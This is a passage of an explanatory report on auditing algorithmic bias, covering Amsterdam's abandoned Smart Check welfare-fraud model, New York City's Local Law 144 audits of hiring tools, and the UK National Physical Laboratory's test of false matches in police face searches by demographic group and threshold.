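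When groups have different base rates, their false positive rates can differ widely even if the score is calibrated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. At a threshold of 0.50, precision is similar, at 73% and 69%, but the false positive rates are 27% and 9%. An auditor who sees only the false positive rates cannot tell whether the model treats people of equal risk differently or the groups differ in risk.

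### What the impossibility result leaves open

The theorem rules out exact equality on all the measures at once, but it allows for a correction that narrows every gap. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result when it writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

Suppose the city had found better information that let the model drop 80 of the 177 wrong flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 60 of the 137 per 1,000 Dutch applicants, while keeping all its correct flags. The gaps between the groups would change as follows:

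| Gap, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.5 |

All four gaps shrink, and fewer people in both groups face a needless investigation. A developer can also make some of the measures exactly equal. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that two groups with different base rates can have equal true positive rates and equal precision if the developer accepts unequal false positive rates.

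Near-equality may be good enough in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that if a small margin between groups is acceptable, many models come close to equality on precision, false positives and false negatives together, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real data sets in which the theoretical result overstated the practical trade-off. Amsterdam's base rates differed by almost 13 points and its model was far from accurate, so near-equality was harder to reach than it would be for a team with an accurate model and similar base rates.

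A model can also have equal error rates across groups because it has become less accurate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) deliberately degraded the risk scores of black defendants. Their false positive rate fell to match that of white defendants once the scores were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.57. Detention under those scores was largely a matter of chance, so the black defendants detained were no longer the riskiest.

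### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam judged Smart Check mainly by the false positive share. An investigation can harm someone who has done nothing wrong, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the efficiency of the predictions.

The choice follows a decision tree from the University of Chicago, used in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's own developers. A developer first chooses between equal representation and equal errors, then decides whether the labels are trustworthy. For a punitive system, one that can hurt the people it selects, the tree leads to metrics based on false positives. The developer then chooses among three of these, which count the people wrongly flagged as a share of different populations.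 The false positive share uses everyone in a group, the false discovery rate uses only the people flagged, and the false positive rate uses only the people who should not be flagged.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an office needs to know only how many flags were wrong and how large each group is. To calculate the false positive rate, the office would also need to know the correct outcomes for applications that nobody investigated.

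But an equal false positive share means unequal treatment of innocent people whenever base rates differ. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, and the base rates were those above, the false positive rate among applicants who had filled in everything correctly would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

Even within the city government, teams chose different bias measures. For a model that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals, City of Amsterdam data scientists mainly used the false positive rate, because they cared most about residents who had not broken the rules. They accepted a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25. Smart Check would have failed that test with its original ratio of 1.70. It would also have narrowly failed on the false positive share, the measure its own team had chosen, with a ratio of 1.29.

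### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the original model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Specialists then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff it was supposed to replace.

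The team tried to correct the bias by nationality with reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) describes the aim of such balancing as making the training data resemble an ideal data set without an unwanted link, in this case between nationality and the label.

The standard version of the technique has three steps. The developer counts the cases for each combination of group and label, then calculates how many there would be if group and label were unrelated, and finally gives each case a weight equal to the expected number divided by the actual one. The following example uses 1,000 invented cases, half of them investigation-worthy:

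| Cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worthy | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases are positive, compared with 43% of the Western ones. After weighting, both shares are 50%. When the developer retrains the model, a mistake on a case with weight 1.25 counts one and a half times as much as a mistake on a case with weight 0.83. The retrained model should be less likely to treat an input as suspicious merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four groups in the same directions.

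After the correction, the model's false positive share on past applications was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in the public Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The first model's figures show how this can happen. If the city had removed 40 wrong flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the false positive share would have been 13.7% in both groups. But the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen from 33% to 28%, while the Dutch rate stayed at 40%.

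The correction also did not help men, and it made the model worse for full-time parents, whom the original had already wrongly flagged more often than people without children. The journalists found this because the city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated data, where reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. It recommends checking each group's error rates as well as the measure that the correction targets.

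### The pilot

The city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. A flag could now lead to a real investigation.

The model was meant to flag fewer people than the old process but flagged more, and it was hardly better at picking out the applications that deserved a closer look. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced them, which would leave the city with no direct comparison for the bias figures.

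Part of the reversal could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 146 of them and 120 of the men, a difference of 22%. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large in about one trial in twelve. Such a gap would be weak evidence of bias against women, but it would not be evidence that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely rule out discrimination.

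### Possible causes of the reversal

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction, but the labels in the training data may be one cause. They recorded the decisions of staff who had biases of their own, and the city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating left room for interpretation. Label bias arises when labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. A model trained on such labels learns the errors as if they were real differences between the groups.

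Label bias also distorts the bias check, because the check treats the labels as correct. Suppose staff had wrongly approved one in ten of the 354 "correct" flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The real number of wrong flags would be 212 instead of 177, and the false discovery rate would be 40.0%, slightly above the Dutch figure. This was the only measure on which Dutch applicants fared worse, and they would no longer do so. In the handbook's decision tree, a developer reaches the false positive share only after answering that the labels are trustworthy.

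A second problem was that more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas the city's ordinary process had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. The model had learned from people whom staff already suspected and then had to score everyone who applied. This distribution shift made a threshold of 0.56 hard to justify. If the original model's error rates for Dutch applicants had held in a group where 7% of cases were investigation-worthy, it would have flagged 27% of the group, and almost nine in ten of those flags would have been wrong. The pilot was not that bad, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes from the excess of false positives that the threshold, which would have been easy to raise, was too low.

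But a lower base rate doesn't explain the change of direction. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a fixed model keeps each group's false positive rate the same if only the base rates change and the faulty and sound applications in each group look as they did before. In the earlier example with an equal false positive share of 15%, those rates were 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. With a base rate of 7% in both groups, the false positive share would become 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants would again have been worse off, but the pilot found the opposite. Something else must have contributed, such as a different mix of applicants, different judgements by the staff who checked the flags, or chance.

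### The objections and the decision to stop

The city had consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on the city's research platform, mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its demand to stop.

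Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to the correction itself. He warned that fairness between two nationalities does not guarantee fairness for women with a migration background. For example, in four groups of 100 people, the model could wrongly flag 30 migrant women, 10 migrant men, 10 other women and 30 other men. The false positive share would be 20% for migrants, non-migrants, women and men, yet migrant women would be wrongly flagged three times as often as migrant men. The totals that Lighthouse Reports received covered one characteristic at a time, so they could not reveal such a pattern. The city's handbook contains a warning to developers about it, but checking combinations of characteristics means using smaller groups, which makes every rate less certain.

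De Zwart's deeper objection was that the city should not judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. A bias check cannot settle that question. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought elected politicians should have debated the issue, but the council did not hear about the project until March 2023, after years of work.

Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023 and later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still presents the favourable results from before the pilot.

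Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a choice to use a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

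## Bias audits required by law: hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants. An independent auditor must check the software for bias every year, using a measure the city prescribes, and the employer must publish the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested Smart Check for bias voluntarily and chose its own measure of fairness.

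### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a score, category or recommendation that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules limit this phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

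Suppose an employer combines a software score with an interview and a written test. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third. A formula is also exempt if people set all its weights, even if those weights are discriminatory.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

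The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but only for people who have applied for a specific job. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) excludes software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to one.

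### The audit, the published summary and the notice

An auditor who helped develop, sell or use the tool does not count as independent. The auditor also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, during the audit. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the people interviewed for *Auditing Work* disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Employers and vendors can choose their own auditor, so even an auditor with no other tie to the company has a reason to keep the client happy.

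The auditor normally uses historical data, the records of real candidates whom the tool has assessed. These records can be pooled from several employers, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the department has not defined statistical significance or what makes test data acceptable. Auditors may not guess anyone's race or sex. They exclude people who did not state it from the calculation and report how many there were.

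Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and results for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

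The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether the fine applies per system, per applicant or per job posting.

### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares this with the most successful group:

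impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The auditor does this for the sexes, then for racial and ethnic groups, and then for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The combinations form the "intersectional" table, which can reveal the kind of pattern that Hans de Zwart warned about in Amsterdam. In an example in the city's rules, a tool scores candidates for "culture fit", and the ratios are 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants. In the intersectional table, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, far lower than either figure suggests. But that ratio is based on only 12 Asian women, 3 of whom did well.

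Because this tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate in the formula with its scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large gap if the employer picks only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

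US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule to interpret such ratios. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage whatever the employer intended. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above 0.8 does not prove that a practice is lawful.

Local Law 144 does not include this rule or set any other pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish the table and keep using the tool without breaking this law. In its guidance, the department reminds employers that other laws prohibit discrimination.

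### How the four-fifths rule and a significance test can disagree

A ratio shows the size of a gap but not whether the gap could be due to chance. A significance test estimates how often a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least as large. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

Here are two invented employers:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
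|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 15 of 30 (50%) | 1,500 of 3,000 (50%) |
| Women selected | 7 of 20 (35%) | 860 of 2,000 (43%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Four-fifths rule | Below 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Chance of such a gap from an even-handed tool | About 30% | Less than 0.001% |

A common version of the test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance:

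z = (rate 1 − rate 2) ÷ √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here r is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. At the small employer the gap is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.143, so z is 1.05. At the large employer the gap is 0.07, but the standard error is 0.0144, so z is 4.86. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The small employer falls below the four-fifths mark on very weak evidence, since selecting one more woman would have raised its ratio to exactly 0.80. The large employer is above the mark, but its tool almost certainly selects women at a lower rate than men. If it had selected women at the men's rate, 140 more would have moved forward.

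The same disagreement occurs in an example in the city's rules. White men have the highest selection rate, with 215 of 412 selected. Black men (95 of 226) are selected at 0.806 times that rate, just above four-fifths, but the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.014). Native American women (7 of 17) are selected at 0.789 times that rate, just below four-fifths, but the gap is not significant (p = 0.37).

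Significance tests can also mislead, because even a trivial gap becomes significant with thousands of applicants, and a fair tool could easily produce one significant result by chance across the 14 groups in the intersectional table. Readers can judge a tool better if the auditor reports the ratio, the test result and the size of each group, rather than just one of these. The law requires the ratio and the group sizes, but not the test.

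### How many employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, might have sent the notice by email, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

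Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio of 0.5 could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is small compared with the cost of such a case. The published audits may therefore show better results than the unpublished ones. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided using the tools at all.

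Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest collection of audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours searching because the city has no central register, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

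### What the published audits contain

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier student study, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because the first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. A full audit has about 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8 and these were scattered at random, about 61% of audits would contain at least one. A single low ratio in a long table therefore means little unless the group is large.

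Gerchick and colleagues found that 41% of the low ratios involved a non-white group whose rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

Missing data make all these ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits most had not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 women and half of the men, for a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 women, their rate would be 95 of 150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

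By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. An employer could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants its tool selected, but the law does not require this.

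Some audits contained no evidence about real candidates. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Because those scores had no connection to the tool, the resulting ratios did not measure its bias. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

Pooled data caused a different problem. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. The rules allow this, but a JetBlue candidate cannot tell from such an audit how the tool treats the company's applicants. Employers can set different thresholds for the same tool, and a pooled ratio can hide a gap at one employer.

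The audits differed even in their basic arithmetic. An impact ratio should not exceed 1, because the highest rate is the denominator, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example whether a very small group counted.

### How the city checked compliance

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

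Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the department could not have found an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

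Finding those employers depended on complaints. The department received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline 12 times to test it, and operators misrouted nine of the calls. They told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would miss many violations, because candidates who never receive a notice are unlikely to know that software assessed them.

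Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first" and cited the small number of complaints. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

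### What the audit leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure accuracy, because the auditor counts which applicants move forward without checking whether they should have. It corresponds to the share flagged in Amsterdam's analysis, except that being selected here benefits the person. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large group, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates.

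The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool measures anything that matters for the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, describes this as the test that US civil rights law applies to any screening device. If the tool tests a skill that the job requires, that can legitimately explain a low ratio. A "culture fit" score unrelated to the work is not justified just because its ratio is high.

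The required tables cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. Yet a video interview tool could mark down someone with a speech impairment, and a CV tool could use the year of a degree as a proxy for age. A disability ratio would be hard to interpret, because disabilities differ so much and many applicants do not disclose them. Testing the tool with people who have particular disabilities would show more than a ratio would.

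The audit also misses exclusion that happens before people apply. Suppose recruiting software invites mostly men to apply, and 900 men and 100 women do so. If the screening tool then selects half of each group, the impact ratio is 1.0. The recruiting software needs no audit, because the people it did not invite never became candidates.

### Is a narrow test better than none?

A narrow test is cheap, and auditors can calculate it without seeing the vendor's code or knowing who would have done the job well, which employers rarely learn about the people they reject. Anyone can check the division in the published tables. Researchers could detect duplicated results, missing data and impossible ratios only because the law had made employers publish those tables. A broader audit of accuracy and relevance would give candidates more information, but it would cost more and leave more room for argument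 about the method.

The law's supporters also expected that publishing the audits would let candidates avoid biased tools and lead vendors to protect their reputations by improving the tools. But few candidates can find the audits, and people who need a job may not be able to turn one down because of poor audit results.

Critics worry that the audits make poor tools look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no audit in which that firm reported a failure. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", a claim that no table of selection rates could support.

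The ratio is useful as a first screen, but the law's weakness is that it requires no action after a bad result. A duty to investigate low ratios and either justify the tool or change it would fix much of this without making the calculation harder. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central register, a standard format and checks on more groups.

### Enforcement in 2026 and *Mobley v. Workday*

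Sam Levine, who had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of the department in January 2026. His first initiatives dealt with hidden fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. By autumn he was paying more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy that relies on enforcing existing laws.

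The department now also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, which removes one of the obstacles Mayuga described. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. But the department's best-known initiatives still concern prices and subscriptions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

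Local Law 144 doesn't set a ratio that hiring tools must meet, so the consequences of a bad ratio depend on discrimination law. Federal protection is weakening because the Trump administration opposes liability for practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. Burrows argues that this removes one of the few ways to hold employers responsible for automated screening. State and city discrimination laws still apply, and individuals can still sue.

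The best-known lawsuit of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success, and he alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. The case concerns age and disability, which New York's audits do not cover. It is also against the vendor, and Local Law 144 does not require vendors to have their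 tools audited.

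## Error rates in real use: face searches by British police

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. Software compares a picture of an unknown person with these photographs and suggests possible matches. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, counted the software's errors, using photographs of people whose identities were known. New York's auditors, by contrast, count which applicants a hiring tool moves forward but don't check whether they were the right ones. The laboratory found that false matches were much more common for some groups than for others.

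### How a search works

Police call this a retrospective search because it uses an image recorded earlier. Live facial recognition scans passing crowds for wanted people. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it as of March 2026.

The picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. Software from the company Cognitec compares the face with every custody photograph, gives each pair a similarity score and lists the photographs with the highest scores. The police can set a maximum length for the list and a minimum score.

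In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says a trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and must look for other evidence. Police treat the result as intelligence and cannot use it as proof.

If the person in the probe image is not in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) measures how often the software returns a candidate anyway:

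FPIR = searches for people not in the database that return a candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the database

Its counterpart, the true positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.

### The test

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Each person appeared in about ten pictures, including custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies. The test database held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with about 30,000 in each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men).

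The software ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the database and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. That result looks nearly perfect, but with no threshold the software also returns wrong people in every search for someone who is not there. The laboratory therefore repeated the analysis at five thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
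|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At 0.80, the rate was also higher for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%), and higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

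At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed about 8% of the people it should have found. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. As in Amsterdam, removing one gap between groups left another, in this case in missed matches. A missed match benefits the suspect but can leave a victim's case unsolved.

Some of these figures are imprecise. The 9.9% comes from only 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The 0.04% for white volunteers has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which is what a single false positive would produce. The gap between the groups is far too large to be chance, but the exact ratio between their rates is unreliable.

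The FPIR also does not measure how many of the returned matches are wrong. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women, of whom 300 are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returns the right person in 298 searches and only wrong people in 69, so 19% of the searches with a result contain no correct match. At 0.70, it returns the right person in 299 searches and only wrong people in 501, which raises the share to 63%. If fewer of the women were in the database, both percentages would be higher.

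### Why the gap grows as the threshold falls

When someone is not in the database, the photograph that scores highest in a search for them is always of another person, and the threshold determines whether the police see it. For Black women, the top score in these searches exceeded 0.70 in 72% of cases and 0.80 in 10%, but never 0.90. For white women, it exceeded 0.70 in 15% of cases and 0.80 in 0.1%. Lowering the threshold therefore produces many wrong matches for Black women before it produces many for white women.

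The difference between the two groups grows from zero at a threshold of 0.90 to 10 percentage points at 0.80 and 57 at 0.70. The ratio shrinks from about 99 to 1 at 0.80 to about 5 to 1 at 0.70. People can therefore disagree about which threshold is worse, depending on whether they use the ratio or the difference. With no threshold, the gap disappears because every search for an absent person returns a wrong face.

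### Who appears in the results

The table sorts searches by the demographic group of the person in the probe image, but a false match harms the person it identifies in the database, who could become a suspect. The two people are usually, but not always, in the same group.

The laboratory estimated who would top the list of false candidates if the people in the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people under arrest. The following figures use its lowest threshold, 0.70:

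| | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false candidates is about nine times their share of arrests. But when the laboratory assumed an equal number of searches for each of the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias does. An assessor who examines only the software would miss this effect.

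### From the laboratory to the police database

The real database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, and every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If each comparison had the same independent chance f of a false match, a database of N photographs would give

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

At a threshold of 0.80, the test result of 2.7% with 180,000 photographs implies an f of about 1 in 6.6 million. With 19 million photographs, the FPIR would be 94%. The real figure is probably lower, because some faces produce many false matches and others hardly any, but the 2.7% clearly does not apply to the police database.

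The mix of people differs too. If the police database resembles the arrest figures, white men make up most of it, but they made up only a sixth of the test database. A white man's photograph would then be compared with far more faces like his than it was in the test, so the gaps between groups could be narrower in real use.

The volunteers' pictures were also sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. CCTV stills are often much worse, as are some custody photographs. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face searches, according to a review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and Scotland's police inspectorate. The review counted 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24. Image quality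 affects the scores, so a threshold that works for portraits may not suit CCTV.

NIST runs a much larger evaluation of face recognition. It tests developers' software on the same large collections of images, including police mugshots, so buyers can compare products fairly. But a ranking of new products does not describe older versions still in use. British police, for example, were searching with version 5.5 of Cognitec's software after an upgrade in 2021. A developer's high rank also doesn't show how well its product performs with a particular force's images, database and threshold.

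A highly ranked system can still be biased. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face comparison software vendor CaraComp, cites an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists. According to that analysis, the most accurate system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio can be this large even when both rates are tiny, so a force would need the rates themselves, at its own threshold, to judge how many people the gap affects.

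### The threshold as a policy decision

The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use internal police documents to describe what happened next. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

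Those two percentages measure how many leads the police lost, but not how many of those leads pointed to the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by 7 percentage points. The loss could be larger with blurred images, because two pictures of the same person then score lower. The police could have measured this loss by following up a sample of the lost candidates and counting how many were the right person.

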